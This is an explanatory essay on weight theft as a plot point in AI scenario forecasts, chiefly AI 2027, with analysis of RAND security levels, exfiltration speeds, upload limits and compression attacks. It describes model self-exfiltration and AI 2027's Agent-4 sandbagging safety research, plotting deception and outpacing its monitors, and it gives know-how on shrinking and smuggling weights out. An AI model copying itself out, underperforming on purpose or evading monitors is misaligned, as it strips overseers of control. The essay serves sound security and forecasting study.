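# Theft of AI model weights as a turning point in scenario forecasts and wargames

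## Model weights, their theft, and how scenarios and wargames are made

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A leading language model's weights fill a file of terabytes, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. In several published scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, a state's theft of such a file is a turning point. The best known is AI 2027, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, China steals a model from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, and gives it to DeepCent, OpenBrain's fictional Chinese rival. Similar thefts occur in exercises where people play governments and AI companies. How seriously to take these thefts depends partly on the file and how well companies guard it, and partly on how people make the scenarios and exercises.

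### What the thief gets

Training a leading model is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights contain the results of the computing, data and research that went into training, so a thief who copies them gets those results without paying the training costs. Security specialists call this copying exfiltration, which means taking data out of a protected system without permission.

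According to RAND, the thief still needs the network's architecture (its layout) and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4.

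Running a stolen model costs a single user almost nothing. But the thief in these scenarios usually wants thousands of copies doing AI research day and night, so the value of the theft depends on how many chips the thief has. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model, and it has fewer chips to spare for experiments and for training a successor.

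Besides a model's weights, thieves can target its algorithmic secrets, the ideas and code behind its training. Some of these secrets are small enough to leak by word of mouth. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, compares a kilobyte a month of valuable secrets with two terabytes of weights. Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but the two figures give a ratio of two billion. The weights are stored on a limited number of servers, while the secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of, by Dean's estimate, around a thousand employees.

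*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 20 experts to compare what a thief gains from stealing model weights and from stealing training methods. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but the thief must still train those models and needs the chips, data and engineers to apply the method. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a project that missed a year of such progress would need nearly three times the computing power for the same result. Close study of stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

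Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without a break-in or a copy of its weights. A company trains its own model on the other model's outputs, which it can often collect as an ordinary customer. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 lines of attack, which range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

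Finally, a model might copy itself to storage outside the servers where its overseers meant to keep it, which Dean calls self-exfiltration. Some defenses work against both human thieves and runaway models. An upload limit, for example, caps how much data can leave a datacenter, so either kind of theft takes longer. An ordinary theft gives a foreign government the model, but after self-exfiltration the copy may be under nobody's control. *Securing AI from exfiltration* therefore treats self-exfiltration as a route to catastrophic loss of control.

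### RAND's five security levels

Writers on weight theft mostly use RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from SL1 to SL5. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, money and time behind them. Each level is the protection a system needs against the class of attack with the same number. The budgets below are for a single operation.

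| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Budget | Duration | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | up to $1,000 | several days | nothing |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | 1, broadly capable | up to $10,000 | several weeks | personal hacking tools |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | about 10 | up to $1 million | several months | major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
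| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | about 100 | up to $10 million | a year | vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | about 1,000 | up to $1 billion | years | state infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The scale ranks operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. Whether China could steal a given model therefore depends a good deal on how badly it wants that model. A company at SL4 could expect to stop most routine attempts but still lose its weights if China made stealing them a national priority.

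RAND's wording is also more cautious for the highest level, SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which would require, among many other measures, a completely isolated network for storing the weights and eight independent layers of security. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

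Dean made the scale stricter for AI 2027. A company reaches a given level for weights only if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of that class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Dean scores the protection of secrets separately. By this standard, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. Lisa Thiergart, in her talk *Security*, similarly guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, because companies do not publish their levels.

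### Scenarios, forecasts and exercises

A scenario is a concrete, dated story of one plausible way events might unfold. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1960s, and Shell made it famous in business during the 1973 oil crisis. Planners usually write several scenarios at once and ask which policies hold up in all of them. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, takes this approach. Its five stories range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and CFG chose them for variety as well as plausibility. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead uses scenarios to rehearse for an emergency. It describes a foreign power stealing a powerful model with an insider's help, then examines how the US government could detect, prevent or respond to the theft. Its stated standard was "*plausibility*, not *certainty*".

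AI 2027 has a bolder stated aim, predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it is a "scenario forecast", the single path the team thought most likely, but said the real future will probably be quite different in many ways. The team wrote it period by period, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded that version and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The title refers to the year they thought AGI (roughly, AI that can do what people can do) was most likely to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later.

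A probability forecast is much narrower, giving the probability of one well-defined event. For example, Dean asked security professionals at workshops whether a state will steal a leading American model before 2030. One can check such forecasts over many questions. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy should happen. But a probability doesn't describe how the theft would happen or what a president would do immediately afterward.

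In a tabletop exercise, people act as governments, companies or AIs, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. Many people also call this a wargame. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it between decision games, which take an hour or two and use players' choices mainly to start a discussion, and full-scale wargames, which last days and can take a year to prepare.

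Exercises are good at exposing gaps that nobody had thought about. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients. Unlike characters in a story, players also work against each other's plans. The person playing China wants China to do well, and will look for a way round whatever the American team has just agreed.

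Getting probabilities from an exercise is harder. The facilitator decides whether a theft succeeds, based on their own beliefs, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the people who ran their game had also designed it and recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. In some exercises, the theft is part of the starting conditions. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise run by the nonprofit behind AI 2027 opens in April 2027 with the weights already in Chinese hands, so playing it repeatedly cannot show how likely the theft was. This group's exercises informed its scenario, and the scenario now supplies the opening of the exercise, so agreement between the two is weak evidence for either.

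### Why a useful story can be an unlikely one

Every detail a writer adds to a story makes the whole less probable. Take a theft story with five steps and invented probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened. An American company builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research within two years (60 percent). A rival state makes a serious attempt to steal it (80 percent). The attempt succeeds (60 percent). The company finds out within a month (50 percent). The US government reacts by taking over the company's security (50 percent).

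0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.072

Each step has at least a 50 percent chance, but the whole story has a chance of about 7 percent. If the story also names the month of the theft, and twelve months are equally likely, the figure drops to 0.6 percent. The first three steps alone, which amount to "a state steals the model", have a 29 percent chance. The chance that some state steals some important model by some route would be higher still, because it adds up the chances of many different stories. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss weight theft because AI 2027 as a whole is improbable, or to find the theft more credible because the story is so detailed.

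The second mistake is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People tend to judge a chain of events more likely than one of those events alone when the chain fits what they already believe. Montgomery and Nelson warn that vivid and frightening scenarios make this worse, and that planners fixate on the scenarios they have seen. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Kanwisher argued that planning around surprise attack encouraged governments to keep missiles on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

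Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, accepts much of this. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that nobody can comfortably write "Then, with 38% probability" in the middle of a story, so readers cannot tell which parts are confident and which are guesses, or which details matter. It defends the method on the grounds that a writer who must keep asking what happens next runs into problems that an abstract argument can skip. While drafting a later scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development, but noticed that neither side would have the technology to check that the other was complying. They had to go back and add a crash program to build it. Finding such problems seems useful for testing plans, even if the scenario never comes true, but it gives little indication of whether a theft will happen.

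### Four questions for any theft story

To compare one story with another, it helps to ask the same things of each.

The date of the theft determines how capable the stolen model is. AI 2027 measures this with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work yields as much progress as a week and a half without AI. A model that speeds up research tenfold is worth much more to a thief than one that speeds it up by half, but a thief who waits for the better model may find it better guarded.

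A company might notice its weights being copied during the theft, an intelligence service might hear of it months later, or nobody might ever find out. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out the theft and how confidently, is separate from detection. Wasil and colleagues point out that a theft is easier to detect once it is over, but detection is less useful then because nobody can take back the weights.

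After a theft, the company that lost the weights can tighten its security. Its government can take over that security work, strike back at the thief's datacenters, open negotiations or do little. A government that merely fears a theft can also take several of these steps, and Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on that case.

The usual measure of a theft's effect is the lag, the number of months by which the second-placed project is behind the leader. A theft can cut the lag to almost nothing overnight, but the lag can grow again. Suppose that both sides now have the same model, and that the leader's extra chips give it a research multiplier of 3 against the thief's 2. After six months, the leader has made as much progress as a team without AI help would make in eighteen months, and the thief has made twelve months' worth, so the leader is ahead by six months of such progress. In a scenario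 with numbers like these, the theft matters mainly because of what the two governments decide to do before the gap reopens.

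## AI 2027: China steals Agent-2

In AI 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. OpenBrain notices almost at once, and the US government retaliates against DeepCent. Eight months later, company executives and government officials have to decide whether to stop using a newer model that may be working against them. The main argument for continuing to use it is that China is only two months behind.

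### The authors and the date

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Co-author Eli Lifland described each person's role in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security and helped write the corresponding parts of the story, so he probably contributed a good deal to the account of the theft. He based some of the security estimates partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote a few drafts to make them more engaging. Commenters included dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts.

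Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. On the biggest points, they wrote what they thought most likely, including when AI would take off, how far governments would get involved, and whether the AIs would be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. The team then filled in specifics that they knew were individually unlikely, because choosing the most likely event for every month would have made the story too uneventful. If a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any one month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at some point in three years is about two in three. A weight theft fits this pattern well, because the team had to put it in some month even though no single month was likely.

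AI 2027 also gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its American rivals. Lifland recalled that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when drafting began. By publication the real race looked closer, but the writers kept the lead because changing it would have meant changing the rest of the plot. Having a single leader makes the theft much simpler, since China has to break into only one company to get the best model in the world.

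Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, so in November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario saying that their medians were later than 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still put more than half of the probability on later years. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project started, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the plot back a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

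Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measurable AI progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 percent. In the scenario, the theft comes 22 months after publication. The world would reach the same point after about 29 months, in September 2027, at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in February 2028 at 65 percent.

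The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported in November that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, in 2027. February 2027 now looks early for a model like Agent-2, but perhaps by less than a year.

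### Steal now or wait

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's weights become a serious target in early 2026, when its model Agent-1 gives the company a research multiplier of 1.5. A year earlier, the worst leak would have been of algorithmic secrets, but now a thief with Agent-1's weights could speed up research by nearly 50 percent. OpenBrain's security is still at SL2. The company is working toward SL3, and defenses against states are far off. According to a footnote, about 5 percent of OpenBrain's staff work on security, but the company mostly stops them from imposing rules that would slow research.

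By the middle of the year, DeepCent is about six months behind. China has roughly 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, much of it on older chips. The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, who had preferred manufacturing to software, commits to an all-out AI effort. He starts merging the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent and directs most new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. But weaker models give researchers less help, so China is also falling behind on algorithms. Stealing OpenBrain's weights would give DeepCent a better model immediately.

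Chinese intelligence already steals algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain all the time. The weights are harder to steal, because OpenBrain has reached SL3 and the file is several terabytes. China's hackers think they can get it with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. So the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, though OpenBrain's defenses may improve in the meantime.

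Stealing Agent-2 would give China roughly twice as much extra research progress by October 2027 as stealing Agent-1 earlier, if a stolen model keeps the research multiplier it had when China took it. Agent-1, stolen in July 2026 with a multiplier of 1.5, would add half a month of progress every month for 15 months, or 7.5 months in total. Agent-2, stolen in February 2027 with a multiplier of 3, would add two months of progress every month for eight months, or 16 months in total.

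Agent-1: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 months

Agent-2: 8 × 2 = 16 months

On these numbers, China should wait unless waiting cuts its chance of success by more than about half. China's shortage of chips would shrink both figures. The choice is much less clear if China can improve what it steals. In the scenario, OpenBrain's later versions of Agent-1 double the pace of research. If China's copy did the same from the start, the early theft would be worth 15 months, nearly as much as the late one, and OpenBrain would have had less time to improve its security.

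The dilemma also depends on China's belief that OpenBrain will notice a theft. If China expected to go undetected, it could steal Agent-1 in July and Agent-2 in February. *AI 2027* never shows the leadership making a decision, and China has not acted by the time Agent-2 exists.

### February 2027

Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The company trains it further every day. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though they have no evidence that it would try to. OpenBrain decides not to release it. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know its full capabilities.

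In AI 2027, Chinese spies inside OpenBrain know what Agent-2 can do. According to the footnotes, the project has several spies, many of them coerced, for example because they have family in China. OpenBrain's secrecy therefore hides less from Beijing than from its own side. The company has promised to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only a release outside the company as deployment, so it tells the British government nothing.

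OpenBrain briefs the US government, partly to stay on good terms with the only people who could stop it. The National Security Council and the Department of Defense are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the technology industry warn against it, and he settles for adding security requirements to the company's defense contract.

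The new security measures come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders recognize how important Agent-2 is and order their spies to steal it. The thieves use an insider's legitimate access to OpenBrain's servers to copy the complete weights in under two hours. Early in the morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House.

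The monitoring doesn't save the weights, but it lets the US government act quickly. Officials see at once that a state was behind the operation, and they are confident enough to retaliate against China the same month. AI 2027 could have described a slower version of events, in which investigators argued for weeks about who did it and the President faced a much harder decision.

Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it has waited too long and put too little effort into placing spies where they would be useful. Its agents regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them. China succeeds because it spent years getting people inside OpenBrain, and it has DeepCent to use the stolen model.

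### The American response

The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another weight theft. The team closes most of the fast connections out of the company's datacenters but keeps the ones between training sites, which need to exchange weights quickly. It monitors those links more closely and adds an extra layer of encryption. By May, officials believe the weights are reasonably safe, largely because another theft like the first would now take months.

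Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect. OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who it fears will leak to the public. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, still goes undetected and sends secrets to Beijing until August, when the government wiretaps employees.

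The President also authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage, because 40 percent of China's AI computing power is now at the Tianwan site, which China has cut off from outside networks. Within weeks of the theft, the risk of war grows as both countries move military forces around Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips that American AI companies use.

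Meanwhile, DeepCent has to get the model running. It has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a mixture of chips that do not work together well. The fix is mostly programming and testing, which Agent-2 is good at. With its help, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs in about a month.

But in March, OpenBrain's researchers and thousands of copies of Agent-2 produce Agent-3, which can do any coding job better than the best human engineer. OpenBrain's research multiplier is 10 by June and 25 in August. In August DeepCent, using a further-trained version of the stolen Agent-2, has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind. New export controls on chips will probably widen the gap.

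Chinese leaders argue about what to do next. The doves want to try again to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people inside a datacenter, and the hawks want to move against Taiwan. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. Officials in Washington consider what such a treaty might look like but mostly prefer to increase their lead.

### "DeepCent is just two months behind"

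In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and raises the multiplier to about 50. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test the new model, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests that Agent-4 was doing the work badly on purpose. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. After seeing these results, the company's safety researchers circulate a memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain.

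The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it help design a model that people can check more easily. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and they fear that pausing unilaterally would give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and the safety researchers ask it to end all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that nobody has proved the model is misaligned, and that DeepCent is "still just two months behind". They argue that a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged China's project, probably with military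 strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. If DeepCent works at less than half of OpenBrain's speed, as it did in August, it needs four or five months to make the progress OpenBrain made in the last two. DeepCent might speed up as its models improve, but OpenBrain could still pause for longer than two months before losing its lead.

The opponents of a pause in October leave out another way the US government could gain time. In August the White House made contingency plans to take computing power from other American AI companies and give it to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. In the slowdown ending, the President does much the same in November.

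### What the theft does in the plot

After the theft, the government puts its own people inside OpenBrain, where previously the President had settled for adding conditions to a contract. The government would probably have become more involved anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicts that hacking will be among the first AI abilities to matter in world politics, since models are improving quickly at coding and hacking doesn't require a laboratory. He expects heavy pressure on governments to step in once AI masters it. Lifland told AXRP that companies also have reason to involve the government, because they want a good relationship with it and might get help protecting their weights. The theft brings the government in sooner, mainly to guard the weights, and officials don't have to decide what to do about a misaligned model until October.

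The theft also takes away most of the time that OpenBrain could have spent on safety. Lifland said that China was well behind before the theft, and that at the October decision it is "still not very far behind because of the model weight theft". The secrets that DeepCent kept receiving, including the design of Agent-3, also helped China keep up. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, similarly warns that the theft of an automated researcher would leave real companies no lead to spend on safety.

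The team tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which OpenBrain slowed down for much longer than two or three months. According to Lifland, they could not find a realistic version because the political assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. The slowdown ending they published depends on luck, since OpenBrain has only a few months to make its models safer and succeeds without being sure that it has.

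Fear of another theft makes OpenBrain less careful about safety. It has already pushed out some of the employees who worried most about it. By September it has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, because the model is a superhuman hacker and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme. But Agent-4 may be plotting against OpenBrain, and the weaker models that monitor it cannot keep up.

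Alexander thinks that fear of China's AI hackers would work against a pause in the real world too. He also thinks a narrow lead is dangerous. If the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider something drastic, such as strikes on American datacenters, rather than accept defeat. At best, he writes, both sides would foresee this and make a deal. Officials who keep racing because China is close therefore run this risk, which the opponents of a pause in October do not mention.

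Both endings include the theft and the two-month lag, and they diverge at the Oversight Committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, which the team wrote first because it seemed the most plausible to them, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and by 2030 misaligned AIs have killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, and humans stay in control.

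## Could a frontier model be copied out in two hours?

In AI 2027, the thieves copy a file of about 3 terabytes out of OpenBrain's datacenters in under two hours. A large datacenter's network can easily carry that much. It is less clear why OpenBrain would still have such fast connections open in February 2027. In the *Security Forecast*, Dean expected leading companies to start restricting them in 2026, and Anthropic had already started in 2025.

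### The forecast behind the theft

Dean's stricter version of RAND's scale gives a thief two months, which makes the size of the file part of the defense. To steal a 10-terabyte model in that time, the thief has to move an average of 5 terabytes a month. A company that keeps outgoing data well below that rate has some protection even after an intruder gets in.

Dean gives these estimates for OpenBrain:

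| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Size of weights | Rate a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1 or 2 TB | 0.5 TB a month |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4 TB | 1 TB a month |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB a month |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 10 TB | 5 TB a month |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 8 TB | 4 TB a month |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB a month |

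Dean rounds the levels down, so OpenBrain counts as level 2 for weights in December 2025, level 3 a year later and level 5 at the end of 2027. The rates don't all fit the definition. The rates from April 2027 on would move the whole file in exactly two months, but moving 8 terabytes at 2.5 terabytes a month would take more than three months.

In Dean's account, companies stay at level 2 through 2025 because they gain more from giving many employees access to the weights than from locking them away. In 2026 the models start to speed up AI research noticeably, and a lead over China becomes worth protecting. The models grow until early 2027 and then shrink, because automated research produces models with the same ability and fewer parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A smaller file is easier to steal, so OpenBrain loses some of the protection that size provided just as its other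 defenses improve.

Moving from security level 3 (SL3) to SL5 takes about 12 months and needs a top-priority government effort, which the theft helps to bring about. Dean had polled people at AI security workshops. Of 27 respondents, 17 agreed that no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen disagreed that the government could achieve SL5 in under six months, even with more than $100 billion and AI security as its first defense priority. A later group of ten gave a 41.5 percent chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate datacenter cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028.

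Dean raised that last figure because, in the scenario, AI progresses faster and the government gets more involved. The December 2027 date therefore applies to the AI 2027 scenario, in which China has already stolen a model and frightened the US government. Dean's reasoning implies a later date without the theft.

### Three terabytes or nine

Based on the table, a leading model should take up about 9 terabytes in February 2027, roughly halfway between the December and April figures. AI 2027 gives Agent-2 about 3 terabytes. Part of the gap could come from how precisely the company stores each parameter. Dean counts one byte per parameter. At half a byte, the model would take up 4.5 terabytes, still about 50% more than Agent-2.

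For a two-hour theft, the difference hardly matters:

3 TB ÷ 7,200 seconds ≈ 420 MB per second

9 TB ÷ 7,200 seconds = 1.25 GB per second

In AI 2027, the datacenter can send out around 100 gigabytes per second. The smaller file needs less than half a percent of that and the larger one just over one percent.

The scenario divides the file among about 25 servers, each sending its share at just under 1 gigabyte per second. If they all sent at once, they would finish in around two minutes but use about a quarter of the datacenter's outgoing capacity. Sending one at a time would use about 1 percent and take around 50 minutes. The servers would have to take turns for the transfer to be inconspicuous, and two hours is more than enough time for that.

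The open connections are a bigger problem for the story than the size of the file. Dean calls restricting fast connections out of datacenters the main challenge in reaching level 3, and expects American companies to take it on in 2026. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is at level 3 by the middle of that year, yet it closes most of its fast connections only after the theft. Closing them on Dean's schedule would have made a two-hour theft much harder. The two accounts can be reconciled. A level 3 company only has to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and OpenBrain might have left some fast links open for its own work, which a spy with administrator access could misuse. But AI 2027 doesn't explain why fast links were still open, even though the two-hour theft depends on them.

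Another objection is that encryption should, in principle, make an insider's login useless to a thief who wants the weights. Nvidia sells AI chips with confidential computing, a feature meant to keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the machine, so that even the server's administrator can't read it. In AI 2027, the thieves also obtain the encryption keys. Whether they could depends on flaws in particular chips, which a story set two years ahead can only assume. Dean thought companies like OpenAI and Anthropic probably relied on confidential computing in late 2024, but he still put them at level 2 because around a thousand employees could work with the weights in their daily research.

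### What an upload limit buys

After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes enough connections that a similar theft of Agent-3's file, which is about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months.

10 TB ÷ 90 days ≈ 110 GB a day ≈ 1.3 MB per second

This is more than 300 times slower than the theft in February. If an alarm goes off an hour after the copying starts and the company cuts the connection, the thief has less than 5 gigabytes, or about 0.05% of the file. In the February theft, an hour's delay could have been long enough for the thieves to copy OpenBrain's whole model.

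*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts by speed. Some are over before anyone can intervene. Others last days or weeks, which gives a security team a chance to notice and stop them. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. The theft of Agent-2 belongs to the first group, so the monitoring system's alert doesn't save the weights. An upload limit moves a theft into one of the slower groups, where monitoring is more useful.

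Limiting outgoing data is difficult because companies have to send data to their customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users, each of whom receives about ten pages of text a day. At 30 kilobytes per user, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, the size of Agent-2. Pictures and sound add far more. A limit high enough to serve that many customers would not, by itself, stop thieves from copying out a model within three months.

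OpenBrain avoids this problem in the spring of 2027 because it keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper to run. If its weight file is also about ten times smaller, it could be copied out in nine days at the same 1.3 megabytes per second. Real companies sell access to their best models, or ones nearly as good, so they need a way to send out replies without letting the weights out too.

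One defense is to check the model's replies for hidden data. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the company controls the seed, the starting number that generates the randomness. Rinberg and colleagues propose sending replies to a second, isolated server, which runs the same model with the same seed and compares the results. The results can differ slightly because chips don't always round numbers the same way. But if someone has hidden data in a reply, some of its tokens will be ones the model was very unlikely to choose with that seed.

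The researchers tested the method on models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check cut the amount of data a thief could hide in replies by more than 99.5 percent. At a company that sends out about a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal a 1-terabyte model would rise from about a day to more than 200 days. But leading models are much bigger than the ones tested, and the check covers only replies to customers, so a thief who got the weights out of the datacenter another way would avoid it.

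### How small the file can get

Shrinking the file shortens the theft in proportion. A fourfold reduction would cut OpenBrain's three months to about three weeks, and a sixteenfold reduction to less than six days.

Companies already compress their models to run them more cheaply. They can usually compress a model about fourfold before quality suffers, and the result has to work immediately. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a reduction of about fourteenfold, though they call it sixteenfold. After repair, its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The repair used a billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion in the original training.

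A 7-billion-parameter model did worse. Compressed about sevenfold, it fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent, and at more than tenfold it fell to 48.5. Its repair training was also 20 times shorter, so the two results are hard to compare. Brown and colleagues suspect that large models compress better than small ones. They compressed a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold, and the numbers stayed close to the originals. But they did not fully test whether the model still worked, so this does not show that a thief could shrink a leading model a hundredfold. Four- to sixteenfold seems a reasonable range to plan for, and it would badly weaken a three-month limit.

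They also worked out how compression changes the odds of getting caught. Their example is a model the size of GPT-4, which they put at 3.6 terabytes, and a thief who can hide only a small amount of data in ordinary text replies. By their formula, the theft takes about 6,000 days. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188. They assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, so the chance of finishing undetected is:

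uncompressed: 0.999^6000 ≈ 0.2 percent

compressed: 0.999^188 ≈ 83 percent

The second figure depends on the defender being very inattentive. If the daily chance of detection were 1 percent, the compressed theft would succeed about 15 percent of the time. Compressing 32-fold would also clearly damage their small model, whose score had already dropped by eight points at about 28-fold.

Defenders can't do much about compression directly. Brown and colleagues retrained a model to make it harder to compress, with a gain of only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. The mark survived ordinary retraining, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. It wouldn't prevent a theft, but it might help a company recognize its own model later. For a service that also produces images or speech,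 they suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that send out the finished files, so that its connection only has to carry text.

One reader who had commented on a draft of AI 2027 guessed that China would also have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4, because models were getting smaller and were getting more of their ability from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A thief might be able to get much of the benefit of that stage by distilling it into a smaller model, without taking the full weights. Other readers thought that distillation through the company's ordinary service would be enough.

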